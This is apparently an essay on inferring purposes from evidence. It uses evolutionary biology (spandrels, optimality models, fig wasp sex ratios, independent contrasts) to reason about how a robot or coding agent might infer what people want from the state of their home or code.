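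This seems right about what doctors need, but it does not justify the 80% figure, because most of the activity ENCODE found may make no difference to patients either. ENCODE now words its claims more carefully. *An expanded registry of candidate cis-regulatory elements* (2026) lists 2.37 million stretches of human DNA that may control genes, and calls them candidates. In the wider debate, which continues, *Genomic indicators of gene function* describes "junk" as the starting assumption, which researchers should give up for a piece of DNA only when they have shown it has a function. Lamm and Veigl, in *A third way to the selected effect/causal role distinction in the great ENCODE debate*, doubt that the two meanings of function are as separate as both sides assumed.

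### Old walls, rules and code

Things that people make also outlive their first purpose and acquire others. The wall between a kitchen and a bedroom extension may once have been an outside wall that kept out the rain, and now it keeps the noise of the dishwasher out of the bedroom. An office may have started asking visitors to sign in during an epidemic to trace infections, and may now use the list to check that everyone is out of the building in a fire. Applying the biologists' distinctions to such things is again an extrapolation.

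Suppose a program waits between requests to a supplier's server. Its version history, which records each change with a date and usually a short explanation, shows that a developer added a one-second wait in 2019 because the server kept crashing. The supplier replaced the server in 2022, so the original reason no longer applies. In 2024 the supplier began charging customers who sent more than 30 requests a minute, and a developer lengthened the wait to two seconds to avoid the charge. Like a feather, the wait began with one function and was later modified for another. A coding agent that read only the 2019 entry would take the wait for a leftover and might delete it.

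The later change reveals the second purpose. If the developer had chosen two seconds in the first place, nobody would have needed to change anything in 2024, and the history would contain no trace of that purpose. The agent could then discover it only by working out what the wait does now.

Whether a thing appeared before its use is weaker evidence about people's purposes than about natural selection, because people plan ahead. Skull sutures that are older than live birth can't have evolved to aid it. But parents may paint a nursery months before the baby arrives, and a builder may run a cable to a wall where nobody will hang a lamp for years. Gould and Vrba object to explaining spare DNA by its future benefits, but their objection doesn't apply to a box of spare fuses, which someone can buy for later use. So when something made by people is older than its use, an assistant needs other evidence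 of whether anyone had that use in mind, such as a plan, an order or a message.

Upkeep is the closest household equivalent of purifying selection. DNA that stays the same while the DNA around it changes is probably doing something useful, and a hedge that stays square while the rest of the garden becomes overgrown probably has an owner who wants it square. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the thing would have changed without selection or upkeep. An untrimmed hedge loses its shape within a year, but a brick wall can stand for a century without attention. A line of code does not decay at all, so its survival for ten years may show only that nobody has opened the file.

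The comparison also has to allow for care that nobody directed at the thing in question. A cleaner may dust every object in a room, and a formatting tool may tidy every file in a project, but neither shows that anyone values a particular ornament or function. If Alice repairs one chair and leaves the others broken, that is stronger evidence that she values that chair. Mattick and Dinger's objection still applies, because if she values the other chairs but hasn't had time to mend them, a robot that uses them as its baseline for neglect will underestimate how much she cares about chairs.

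Even strong evidence that someone maintains a thing seldom shows why they do it. Someone who repaints a gate every spring may like the colour, want to prevent rust, or have a lease that requires it.

| Evidence | Why it arose | Why people keep it | What it does now |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is older than a particular use | Counts against that use, unless someone planned ahead | Little | Little |
| A note from the time gives a reason | Strong, if the note is honest and complete | Some, if the reason still applies | Little |
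| Someone later altered it to suit a new use | Little | Strong, if the use continues | Some |
| Someone looks after it more than similar things nearby | Little | Shows that someone wants it, but seldom why | Little |
| People rely on it today | Little | Some | Strong |

An assistant that serves the people who live or work somewhere now should care most about what a thing does for them, which makes it closer to the doctor than to the evolutionary biologist. But listing every present effect would repeat ENCODE's mistake, because nearly everything in a house does something. The jar on Alice's shelf casts a shadow, collects dust and props up the cookbooks. Only propping up the cookbooks is likely to matter to her, even though it was never one of her targets. If a robot moved the jar and the books fell, the fact that she had put the jar there because of the child would not excuse the robot's mistake.

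Her reasons for keeping the jar there are the next best guide, since they usually show which of its effects she values. They are incomplete because people also depend on things they never look after or think about, such as the wall that holds up the floor above. Requiring a long record of care would also exclude too much. A robot that protected only what a family had kept through several moves would neglect the medicine someone started taking last week, much as comparing human DNA with mouse DNA misses most of what matters in the human DNA.

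The original purpose usually matters least of the three to present users, but it is often worth finding out. Knowing it helps the assistant decide what to check, such as whether the old server is still running, and it may become relevant again if a small child comes to stay. Sometimes people value the history itself. A family may keep a grandmother's clock that stopped years ago, and a robot that judged the clock by what it does now would miss why they keep it.

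## Asking what would have happened without the goal

Before attributing any of these purposes to Alice, a robot should estimate how likely the feature would have been without that purpose. It can do this with a *null model*, which predicts what people would have left behind if the proposed goal had played no part but everything else had been the same. If the feature is nearly as likely under the null model as it is with the goal, it provides little evidence of the goal.

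We can estimate how often Alice's vase would survive without her supposed wish to keep it whole. The estimate depends on the constraints, such as where the walls and doors are, and on the physical dynamics, meaning what happens to things when people touch them or leave them alone. A vase stays whole until something knocks it over, and it never mends itself. The estimate also includes all the other goals Alice seems to have, such as getting to the door quickly.

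A null model can easily leave out Alice's other goals, which makes the evidence that she cares about the vase look much too strong. Suppose the room has 25 squares, the vase stands on one of them, and the null model has Alice step onto a random square 100 times. The vase would survive with a probability of 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 0.017, so finding it intact could favour the hypothesis that she cares by as much as 59 to 1. But if she only walks straight from her desk to the door, she may never have gone near the vase.

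### Ninety-nine safe routes

Suppose Alice has 100 equally good routes to the door, and only one of them breaks the vase. As before, β is 1, each trip is a separate choice, and breaking the vase lowers her reward by 2 units if she cares about the vase. If she doesn't care about it, she takes a safe route with probability 0.99, and the vase survives ten trips with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904.

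If she does care, the dangerous route has a weight of e⁻², or about 0.135, and each of the others has a weight of 1. She takes a safe route with probability 99/99.135, or about 0.9986, and the vase survives ten trips with probability 0.986. Ten safe trips therefore favour the penalty by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.986/0.904), compared with 288 to 1 when half the routes break the vase.

A robot that initially gave a 1% chance that Alice cared would now put it at about 1.1%. A larger penalty would hardly strengthen the evidence, since the ratio cannot exceed 1.11 (1/0.904). Alice would have to make about 650 safe trips for the evidence to reach 288 to 1. The result also depends on how many routes are dangerous. If 20 of the 100 routes broke the vase, ten safe trips would favour the penalty by about 6.7 to 1, so a robot needs a fairly good idea of which routes Alice might have taken.

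It also needs to know whether the trips were separate choices. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Daniel Dennett (1995) imagines a village where every door has its hinges on the left. If there are 20 doors and each builder tossed a coin, the chance of this is about one in a million, and a visitor might well look for a purpose. But perhaps the first builder tossed a coin, the others copied the result, and the latchmakers then made latches only for doors of that kind. The chance is then one in two, and the hinges are on the left for no reason. Similarly, if Alice picked a route on her first day and has kept to it since, her ten trips are only as informative as one.

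### When the starting point is unknown

A null model can also go wrong by allowing too few possible pasts. In the main experiments of Shah and colleagues, where the program inferred a positive reward for carpets and ignored the distant vase, it was given Alice's exact starting state. They then ran it again without that information, treating every possible state of the room as an equally likely starting point. The inferred reward for carpets became slightly negative, close to zero, and the robot went around the distant vase.

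The carpet error disappeared because the program had more histories to consider. With one known start, only a few histories led to the room as the robot found it, and most of them crossed a carpet, so a liking for carpets made them a little more probable. With many possible starts, plenty of histories avoided the carpets, and the liking no longer helped explain the room. Shah and colleagues describe the original error as overfitting, which means drawing a general conclusion from the accidents of a small sample.

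The distant vase was safe because no sensible route from Alice's real starting point to her goal, a black door, went near it. But if she had started at the purple door, the shortest route would have broken the vase. Once the program accounted for that possibility, the vase's survival became evidence that she might have taken care not to break it.

The extra starting points also weakened some correct inferences. The penalty for breaking the ordinary vase shrank because Alice never had a chance to break it in many of the new histories. The program also inferred less interest in apples, since the basket might already have held one or two when she began. In the battery room, it inferred a very slight preference for the train losing charge, because in some histories Alice had let the train stop when she could have supplied a battery. The robot still picked apples and kept the train running.

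Learning where Alice started can strengthen or weaken the inference that she cares about the vase. Suppose she made all ten trips from one of two places, and the robot thinks each equally likely. No route from the first place goes near the vase, but half the routes from the second break it. The vase then survives with probability 0.50 if she doesn't care and 0.64 if she does, so its survival favours caring by 1.28 to 1. The ratio would be 1 to 1 if the robot knew she had used the first place, and in the hundreds if it knew she had used the second.

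Shah and colleagues concluded that a designer need not be especially careful about the assumed starting points, although they warned that this might hold only in their small simulated rooms. I would be more cautious about the distant vase, because Alice actually started in the corner and never put it at risk.

The robot protected the vase because it considered journeys the person could have made but didn't. It would have protected a cobweb in the same place for the same reason. Considering many possible pasts is sensible when the robot doesn't know what happened, but if nobody endangered the vase, its survival isn't real evidence that anyone cared about it.

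### What the builders of San Marco could have done

Every null model relies on constraints, which are easy to add without checking. Gould and Lewontin did this in their opening example when they treated the spandrels of San Marco as a necessary result of putting a dome on rounded arches.

Dennett replied that this is either false or beside the point, depending on what "spandrel" means. San Marco has smooth, curved triangles of masonry called pendentives. If these are the spandrels, the builders had alternatives, such as the squinch, a small arch built across a corner. Byzantine builders had used squinches since about the seventh century. If a spandrel is whatever fills the gap between dome and arches, something has to go there, but the builders still had to choose what. Dennett thought they chose pendentives mainly for their looks. Their smooth surface suits mosaics, and the builders rounded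 off the edges so that the mosaics could continue onto the arches.

Dennett had also assumed that squinches could have replaced the pendentives at San Marco. In 1996 the engineering historian Robert Mark showed that pendentives are structurally essential, as Steadman recounts in *The spandrels of San Marco (or rather, the pendentives)*. They carry the dome's load to its supports, and heavy masonry behind them stops the dome from pushing those supports outwards. Squinches would have worked only for much smaller domes. Dennett (1996) accepted the correction in *One Fan's Pratfalls* and argued that it made San Marco an even worse example of a by-product, since the pendentives were structural adaptations as well as aesthetic ones.

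That is fair, but the correction also weakens his argument about the mosaics. The relevant null model is builders who want a large dome on four arches and don't care about mosaics. If they would have chosen squinches half the time, the pendentives could favour the mosaic explanation by up to 2 to 1. If squinches could not hold the dome, they might have used pendentives every time, and the pendentives would then be no evidence about mosaics. The rounded edges are better evidence, because builders who only had to support a dome would have had less reason to make them.

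In *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, Gould (1997) defended the narrower claim that there must be four pendentives, and that they must be roughly triangular, whatever they do for the structure. All but one of San Marco's domes have a four-part design, although the domes are round and nothing in their structure requires it. Gould also extended "spandrel" to cover any space left over by another design decision. His biological examples include snails that brood their young in the umbilicus, the hollow that a shell leaves as it coils. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, he stressed that by-products can have important consequences.

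Gould is right about the number and shape of the triangles if we take the dome and its four arches as given. But the builders also chose the dome and arches, and Dennett argued that they built the domes mainly to display mosaics. Whether the triangles were unavoidable depends on which earlier decisions the null model holds fixed. Anyone who calls a feature unavoidable should say what made it so and show that the alternatives would have failed.

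In biology, this question includes whether selection could have acted at all. *Spandrels and trait delimitation* (2019) points out that selection needs variation to work on, so it could be a serious error to call a trait an adaptation if it could never have been different. It is also an error to assume that a trait could not vary when nobody has looked for variants. One test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is to compare lineages that have the supposed constraint with lineages that lack it but are otherwise alike. If they turn out differently, the constraint has had an effect.

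A coding agent can sometimes test a constraint directly. With the dates stored as text, for example, it could change the format in a copy of the program and see what breaks. This would show what is possible now, but not what the company's first database allowed. Even if an alternative was possible then, people may never have considered it. Dennett takes up Gould's point that the QWERTY keyboard never had to compete against many of the layouts that might have beaten it. Its survival is therefore no evidence that people preferred it to those layouts.

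Biologists disagree about whether constraints are rivals to adaptive explanations or part of their background. Those who build optimality models usually take the second view, since every such model must assume some limits on what selection can produce. For a null model, both views are partly right, because the same constraints belong in the models with and without the goal, but they become a rival explanation when the model without the goal predicts the feature by itself.

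### By-products need evidence too

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd argues that weak evidence for a goal does not justify calling a feature a by-product. Her best-known example is the female orgasm. In 1979, Donald Symons proposed that it exists because of strong selection for the male orgasm, without which men would not normally reproduce. The tissue responsible appears early in development, long before the sexes differ in form, and both sexes keep it. Men have nipples for much the same reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lloyd's 2005 analysis of the evidence supports Symons's account.

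That account requires that selection favoured orgasm in men and that the relevant tissue has a common origin in both sexes, and either claim could turn out to be false. If the tissue developed separately in women, or appeared only after the sexes had diverged, the explanation would be hard to defend. *Consciousness at sea* (Mikhalevich, 2025) reports Lloyd's argument that by-product explanations are therefore not "null" hypotheses of no effect. They need an adaptive explanation of one trait and a developmental explanation of how the other came with it, so they may require more evidence than an adaptive explanation alone.

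The developmental evidence is good evidence that orgasm in women began as a by-product, but weaker evidence that selection never favoured it afterwards. To show that, researchers would also need evidence about whether it has affected women's reproduction.

A by-product explanation can be as detailed as any adaptive one. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) describes a mathematical model in which selection acts directly on the number of mature ovarian follicles, and large brains and long childhoods evolve as by-products. In the model, larger brains typically increase fitness early in the simulated history and slightly reduce it late. Reproducing a pattern doesn't prove that evolution took the same path, but the model specifies what selection acted on and how the brain was connected to it, so other researchers can test both claims.

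Biologists still disagree about what to assume before such evidence is available. *The Elephant and the Spandrel* (2024) interprets George Williams's caution about adaptation as a rule that biologists should use the word only when they can demonstrate selection. *Splendor and misery of adaptation* (2016) argues that claims about adaptation must be checked against a neutral null model, in which selection plays no part. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, whom Mikhalevich quotes, starts from the opposite assumption, that living things have their present design because it is or was advantageous.

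Adaptationists have a good general reply to Lloyd and to Gould. Dennett says it is never a mistake to ask what a feature is for, even when the answer is "nothing", because a biologist who doesn't ask may miss a function. Asking doesn't commit anyone to finding a purpose everywhere. In Dennett's example, even a perfectly designed factory would produce waste paper, which has no purpose, although the system that collects it does. Adaptationists also argue that new mutations eventually remove genetic constraints, so anyone who explains a trait by an ancient constraint should be able to say why the constraint has lasted.

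Lloyd could accept most of this, because one can ask what a feature is for and still demand evidence for the answer. It is harder to say when to presume that a feature has a function. Mikhalevich, a critic of adaptationism, allows that a very complex trait that takes many resources to develop and maintain probably does something important, even if nobody knows what. But complexity alone is a poor guide. As *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (2023) points out, the turbulent blood flow that produces the heart's sounds has an intricate structure and can predict physical exertion, which might suggest that the sounds help the heart to work.

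In a house, too, effort is probably a better guide to purpose than intricacy. The cables behind a television can form a more intricate pattern than anything else in the room, but they tangle without anyone's effort. A model railway that fills a spare room takes months of work, and its presence is very hard to explain with a null model in which nobody wanted it. The tangled cables still need an explanation. If a robot attributes the tangle to people plugging in one device after another, it should expect the newer cables to lie mostly on top. That explanation is incomplete if someone has tied the cables together with labelled straps.

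## Testing the exact predictions of a proposed goal

A proposed goal becomes more credible if it correctly predicts details of the outcome, just as a guess about why cables are tangled becomes more credible if it also predicts which cables lie on top. Biologists test proposed goals this way by comparing real organisms with a calculated optimum.

The calculation is called an *optimality model*. Its three parts are the options open to the organism, the quantity it supposedly maximises (usually some measure of reproductive success), and the constraints, which limit the options or determine what each one leads to. These parts together give the best option. In the program that studied Alice's room, they were her possible moves, a reward function and the rules of the room.

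### How many sons a wasp should have

W. D. Hamilton built one of the best-known optimality models in 1967. In it, several mothers lay their eggs in the same patch, and their offspring mate there before the daughters fly away. A mother who produces many sons wastes eggs, because her sons compete with one another for the same few mates. The model calculates what share of her eggs should be sons.

Suppose two mothers share a patch and have 100 eggs each. A mother's success is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons mate with. If both mothers lay 50 sons, each scores 50 + 50 = 100. If one of them switches to 25 sons, she has 75 daughters, and her sons are a third of the males in the patch, so they mate with about 42 of the 125 females and her score rises to about 117. Once both mothers lay 25 sons, each scores 150, and neither can do better by changing. If one of them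 switched to 20 sons, she would score 148.9, and with 30 she would score 149.1.

In general, if n mothers share the patch, the others lay a share r of sons and one mother lays a share x, her success per egg is

1 − 2x + nx / (x + (n − 1)r)

At the stable share, a mother who does the same as the others (x = r) gains nothing from a small change. This happens when −2 + (n − 1)/(nr) = 0, which gives

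r = (n − 1) / (2n)

The predicted share of sons is 0.25 for two mothers and 0.4 for five, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of mothers grows. The formula gives zero for a single mother, which can't be right. Hamilton pointed out that she needs just enough sons to fertilise her daughters.

Fig wasps suit this model unusually well. The mothers crawl into a fig, lay their eggs and usually die inside, so researchers can count them, and the young mate before the females leave. The predictions need one correction because brothers and sisters often mate with each other, which in wasps makes daughters, but not sons, more closely related to their mothers. In a species where two mothers typically share a fig, every prediction falls by a seventh, so 0.25 becomes 0.214.

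In *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, Greeff and Kjellberg (2022) compared 36 data sets from 25 species with the corrected formula. The predicted trend held in almost all data sets. Figs with two mothers had a smaller share of sons than figs with one in only 2 of 33 data sets. The exact values fit less well. The share of sons was on average 0.015 below the prediction with two mothers and 0.043 below it with three, where 17 of 20 species fell below the prediction.

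These misses are small and barely reduce a mother's success. Greeff and Kjellberg calculated that a mother with 210 eggs, whose best number of sons is 45, loses only about 0.1% of her success if she produces 42 or 48 sons instead. In a large population, selection can act on even smaller differences, but only if conditions stay the same for long enough. They rarely do, since the best number of sons also depends on how many eggs the other mother lays.

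Even the rise in the share of sons as more mothers share a fig has a rival explanation. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, studied five species whose mothers lay most of their sons first. When they killed mothers after one hour, 66% to 70% of the offspring were male, compared with 14% to 21% when mothers lived out their lives. Mothers in a crowded fig get in one another's way and lay fewer eggs, and the eggs they don't lay would mostly have been daughters. The share of sons therefore rises with the number of mothers even if no mother responds to the others. In one species, Wang and colleagues put up to 70 mothers in a fig, and the share of sons reached 70%, well past Hamilton's limit of 50%.

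That result is less damaging than it looks, because such crowds rarely occur in nature and selection could not have prepared the wasps for them. Laying sons first may also be a simple way of getting roughly the right share of sons. Some mothers in two other species do seem to respond to company. When researchers added wasps that could not produce offspring, the one fertile mother laid more sons. But both explanations predict a rising share of sons, so we can't use that rise to decide between them.

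### Dung flies at the cowpat

The biologist Geoffrey Parker used similar reasoning to predict how long male dung flies should mate. A longer mating fertilises more of the female's eggs, but each extra minute adds less, and the male could spend it looking for another female. Suppose, with invented figures, that finding and guarding a female takes 100 minutes, and that a male fertilises 60% of her eggs in 20 minutes of mating, 80% in 40 and 85% in 60. Mating for 40 minutes then gives him the most eggs per minute, counting the time spent finding and guarding. If finding and guarding a female took only 20 minutes, he would do better to mate for 20.

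To find the real curve, Parker irradiated some males so that the eggs they fertilised would not hatch, which let him tell which of two males had fertilised an egg. The last male to mate fertilised over 80% of the eggs still to be laid. Parker recalls in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications* that the time males actually spent mating was "in the general area predicted". This supports the idea that males balance fertilising more eggs now against mating with other females later. But "general area" doesn't specify how large a miss would have counted against the model.

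Parker also studied how long males wait at one cowpat before moving to the next. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (Potochnik 2008) describes how Parker checked the assumptions separately, by measuring how often females arrived at cowpats of different ages and how long a male took to find another cowpat. The measurements confirmed that, given how long the other males stayed, males that left early and males that left late had equal chances to reproduce.

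A prediction can match the data overall but fail when the data are examined more closely. Male dung flies also fight over females, and the lengths of these fights seemed to fit a model in which the less persistent male gives up first. *Dung Fly Struggles* reports that the data no longer fit the model once they were split into categories.

### What Orzack and Sober ask of a test

Biologists can look at the same data and disagree about whether a model fits. *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (Orzack and Sober, 1994) gives the example of one set of sex ratios from a parasitic wasp. One book described them as meeting the predictions "with incredible precision", while another author saw "a great deal of scatter". Neither had a statistical standard for a bad fit.

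Part of the trouble is that people use a good fit to support different claims. Orzack and Sober distinguish three, each stronger than the one before:

- Natural selection played some role in the evolution of the trait.
- Natural selection was an important cause of it.
- Natural selection is enough to explain the trait, and the trait is locally optimal, which means better than the alternatives realistically open to that population. (An elephant that escaped predators by flying is not a realistic alternative.)

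A gene variant with a tiny advantage in a small population fits only the weakest claim, because its fate depends almost entirely on chance. Selection can also be important without producing the best trait. If animals with two different versions of a gene do best, some of their young will still inherit two copies of the same version, so the best combination can never spread to the whole population.

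To test the strongest claim, a biologist builds a model in which selection is the only force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the biologist then compares its accuracy with that of a model that adds influences such as chance or genetic constraints. The selection-only model has to predict both the direction of a trend and the actual numbers, within normal sampling error. It also has to fit all individuals equally well.

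A prediction about individuals has to be checked in individuals, because a group can match it even when none of its members do. Suppose a model predicts that each wasp will dig its own nest 60% of the time and enter another wasp's nest 40% of the time. If 60% of the wasps always dig and 40% always enter, the population will show exactly the predicted mixture, although no wasp behaves as predicted. The household that settled on 20 degrees is a similar case.

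| Result of the test | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The numbers fit, and individuals fit equally well | Selection is enough, and the trait is locally optimal |
| The numbers fit the group, but individuals differ or nobody measured them | Selection was important |
| Only the direction is right | Selection was important |
| Even the direction is wrong | Selection may have played some role |

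Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of published tests and found only two sets of studies that met both demands on the evidence. One followed digger wasps, which choose between digging a burrow and entering an existing one about a dozen times in a six-week adult life. In New Hampshire, the observed mixture of choices matched the prediction and individual wasps did not differ significantly. In Michigan, the model failed. The other set examined sex ratios in 12 strains of the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*. Most strains changed their sex ratios in the predicted direction, but the ratios did not match the predicted values, and some strains came closer than others. Of all these tests, only the one in New Hampshire properly supported the strongest claim.

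They suggested that 40 or 50 well-designed studies could show whether most traits are locally optimal, and thought biologists might complete them in about ten years. In *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, Zhang (2022) reports that nobody had carried out such a project and doubts that anyone could, partly because biologists have no agreed list of traits from which to draw a fair sample. This is a serious objection to a verdict on evolution as a whole, but it does not affect the test of a single trait.

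### Objections to the protocol

Brandon and Rausher (2017), in *Testing Adaptationism*, a reprint of their 1996 reply, call both Orzack and Sober's hypothesis and their method "seriously flawed". They argue, among other things, that whether a trait is locally optimal is a separate question from whether selection produced it, so a test of selection's importance should not rely on optimality models. Orzack and Sober themselves accept that selection can act alone without producing an optimum. A failed optimality model therefore doesn't show that something other than selection was important.

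Brandon and Rausher also ask how far back the explanation should go. Zhang illustrates this with a trait that has three variants. The best is rare and disappears by chance, and selection then spreads the second best through the population. Selection alone explains the result if the account begins after the loss, but not if it begins before. Brandon and Rausher propose starting when all the relevant variants exist. Similarly, Alice may have chosen the best sofa in the shop after a better one had sold out the day before. Her wishes explain her choice among the sofas that were left, but don't fully explain why this sofa is in her room.

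The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Godfrey-Smith with a further worry about comparing the models. The fuller model has more parts to adjust, so it will usually fit the data better, even if the extra parts only capture accidents. This is overfitting, the same problem that produced the program's bias toward carpets. A fairer comparison would fit both models to one set of data and score them on another.

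Potochnik objects that most biologists aren't making the strongest claim. They often use a model merely to explore whether an idea is plausible, or to describe what selection favours while accepting that other influences may have moved the trait away from it. For these purposes, the model's predictions need not match the data exactly. A mismatch can even be useful, because it reveals something to explain that nobody would have noticed without the optimality model. When a model of sex ratios failed for *Nasonia*, Orzack proposed that a mother detects a chemical signal left by an earlier mother and responds to it imprecisely. A small earlier brood would leave a weak signal, which she might miss.

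Potochnik is right that a model can be informative without being complete, but relying on an incomplete model supports a weaker conclusion. A model that gets only the direction of Alice's wishes right is enough for a robot that has to avoid breaking a vase, but not for one that has to weigh the vase against a battery.

### Rescuing a goal after it fails

Every prediction depends on the constraints as well as the goal, so someone who wants to keep the goal can always blame the constraints when a prediction fails. Sometimes this is correct. But someone who adds a new constraint after each misfit will eventually fit any data, and the fit will then provide no evidence about the goal. Orzack and Sober therefore require independent grounds for a new constraint, and they also require the revised model to fit individuals equally well.

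The research on fig wasps shows how to do this properly. Greeff and Kjellberg list about a dozen possible reasons why figs contain too few sons, and several have faced tests of their own:

- *Two species in one fig.* Researchers who mistake two species for one will count too many mothers and predict too many sons. Genetic tests have found such mixtures, and separating the species improved the fit in at least one case.
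- *More deaths among male larvae.* In one species about 23% of male larvae died, compared with less than 7% of females. In another, females were more likely to die, so this can't be assumed for every species.
- *Bacteria that favour daughters.* Bacteria called *Wolbachia* skew sex ratios in many insects and infect more than 80% of fig wasp species. But pollinating species with and without them have similar sex ratios.

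The genetic tests are the best example to follow, because they could have found only one species in each fig. A successful model's assumptions need checking too, since two errors can cancel out. Millstein reports in a review of the book *Adaptationism and Optimality* that the fig wasp researchers Herre, Machado and West want such checks added to Orzack and Sober's requirements.

If a robot thinks Alice likes walking on carpet, but she never uses the carpet in the study, it might explain this by supposing that the study is too cold. It could check the temperature with a thermometer. If it instead assumes the study is cold just to keep its theory about Alice's goal, it hasn't tested that theory.

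### Checking an inferred reward

Applying this kind of test to the rewards that programs infer for people is an extrapolation from biology, but the procedure is fairly simple:

1. Set aside some details of the room before inferring anything, and decide how large a mismatch would count as a failure.
2. Infer the weights from the remaining details.
3. Simulate many noisily rational Alices with those weights, and record what they do to the details set aside.
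4. Repeat the simulation with a null model that leaves out the supposed goal and refits the other weights.
5. Compare both sets of predictions with the real room.

A proposed goal must be tested on details that were set aside during fitting. Shah and colleagues' program fits its weights to the observed room, so a simulated Alice will tend to reproduce the features used in the fitting. When a program is fitted to someone's actions instead, the best weights make the simulated person's average feature totals equal the real person's. If the real person spent 12 steps on carpet, the simulated one will too, on average. The fitting produces this match, so it isn't evidence that the person likes carpet.

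Suppose two equally long routes lead to the kitchen, and one has four more squares of carpet. If Alice values each square at 0.5 units and β is 1, she will take the carpeted route about 88% of the time, or roughly seven times as often as the other. If she did not care about carpet, she would use both equally. The robot can test this prediction by comparing the wear on the two doorsteps, provided it did not use that wear to infer the weights. If the wear is about equal, the prediction that she likes carpet has failed, even though it helped to explain the threadbare line in the living room.

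A mismatch can also come from a wrong assumption about time. Shah and colleagues' program assumed that Alice had 100 steps, so it inferred from two apples that she hardly wanted any. To see why, suppose fetching an apple takes ten steps, β is 1, and every ten steps Alice chooses between fetching an apple and doing something else. In 100 steps, she had ten choices and fetched an apple twice. The best estimate is then a 20% chance of fetching one each time, which means that an apple is worth about 1.4 units less to her than the alternative. If she had only 20 steps, she fetched an apple at every opportunity, which suggests that she likes them.

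Both explanations fit the two apples, but they predict different things for the next 20 steps. Under the first, Alice will add 0.4 apples on average. Under the second, if an apple is worth 2 units more to her than the alternative, she will add about 1.8. If the robot leaves the apples alone and later finds four in the basket, that favours the second explanation by about 19 to 1. If it still finds two, that favours the first by about 45 to 1. The robot loses much less by waiting 20 steps than by serving the wrong goal for months.

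In the battery room, the train's state showed that it had received its battery just before the robot arrived. If Alice had been acting for the assumed 100 steps, she must have waited until the 98th to put it in. Shah and colleagues remark that hardly any reward function would explain this. When no plausible goal predicts what happened, the robot has good reason to doubt its assumption about time before concluding that Alice wanted to insert the battery late. When the program was given the exact starting state, it could often detect the problem itself, because Alice could not have got from there to the observed state in the assumed number of steps.

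With the wrong time span, the robot in these experiments still did about as well as it would have by following its instructions alone. Shah and colleagues warned that real homes might be harder, because people make long plans and a robot may see only part of one.

We should also expect people to miss exact predictions more often than wasps do. Selection can slowly remove a difference of one part in a thousand, but few people would rearrange a kitchen to save half a second a day. A pan slightly too far from the stove is therefore weak evidence against a wish for convenience, though a pan in the attic is much stronger. The robot should expect close agreement with a prediction only where a mismatch would bother Alice enough for her to correct it.

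No test of this kind can expose the anti-rational Alice, because simulating her gives the same predictions as simulating the careful one.

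## Comparing independent cases

A supposed goal may predict one case correctly by luck, so it helps to check others. If a feature serves a purpose, it should appear where the need exists and not elsewhere. If tall teeth help horses cope with gritty grass, horses that graze should have taller teeth than horses that browse on leaves. If people lay rugs to protect the neighbours below from noise, rugs should be more common in upstairs flats than in bungalows.

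Fitch (2012) argues in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* that comparing species can also distinguish an adaptation to one species' own problems from a constraint that applies to a much wider group. But the strength of any comparison depends on how many independent cases it contains, and these are easy to overcount.

### Why related species are not separate cases

In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, Felsenstein (1985) imagines two species that diverged long ago and now differ in both brain and body weight. Two points always lie on a line, so these two species can't show that the weights evolve together. Then each species gives rise to 100 daughter species almost identical to itself. A biologist who picks 50 of the 200 species at random will probably find a significant correlation, even though the daughter species add almost no evidence. Random sampling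 doesn't help, because every species in the sample is nearly a copy of one of the original two.

Felsenstein also simulated 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives, with two traits that evolved independently. An ordinary statistical test found a significant relationship between the traits (P < 0.05), meaning that unrelated traits should produce such a strong pattern less than 5% of the time. But the test treated the species as 40 independent points when there were really closer to three.

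Thousands of living mammal species have both hair and mammary glands, but each feature evolved only once. According to *Evolutionary sample size and consilience in phylogenetic comparative analysis*, a commonly used statistical model still supports the conclusion that their evolution was correlated.

Felsenstein allowed one exception. If a trait responds almost immediately to selection in the current environment, each species can be treated as an independent case, regardless of ancestry. He doubted that this happens often, and asked biologists who assume it does to say so.

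### Independent contrasts on a four-species tree

Felsenstein solved this by comparing changes since related species separated. The difference between two sister species arose after they split, so it is independent of the difference between another pair elsewhere on the tree. Biologists call these differences *independent contrasts*.

*Independent Contrasts* (Lewis, 2026) gives a small example with two traits, X and Y. Species A and B split one unit of time ago, and so did C and D. The ancestors of the two pairs had separated 10 units before that.

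| Species | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | −96 |
| B | 32 | −92 |
| C | 19 | 140 |
| D | 17 | 146 |

If we treat the species as four independent points, the correlation between X and Y is −0.97, with a P-value of 0.034. Felsenstein's method goes as follows:

1. Subtract B from A, which gives −4 for X and −4 for Y. Subtract D from C, which gives 2 and −6.
2. Estimate each pair's ancestor. The branches are equally long here, so the estimate is the plain average: 30 and −94 for the first pair, 18 and 143 for the second. If one branch were shorter, that species would get more weight.
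3. Subtract the second ancestor from the first, which gives 12 and −237.
4. Put the contrasts on the same scale. The method assumes that traits wander at random, so that the expected squared difference grows in proportion to time. A and B have had two units of evolution between them, one each, so we divide their contrast by √2. We do the same for C and D.

The two ancestors are 20 units of evolution apart, but we divide their contrast by √21 because each ancestor's value is only an estimate, made by averaging two living species. The error in each estimate is equivalent to an extra 0.5 units of evolution.

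| Contrast | X | Y | Time | Scaled X | Scaled Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −4 | −4 | 2 | −2.83 | −2.83 |
| C minus D | 2 | −6 | 2 | 1.41 | −4.24 |
| First ancestor minus second | 12 | −237 | 21 | 2.62 | −51.72 |

The correlation between the scaled contrasts is

Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²) = −133.4 / √(16.86 × 2,700.7) ≈ −0.63

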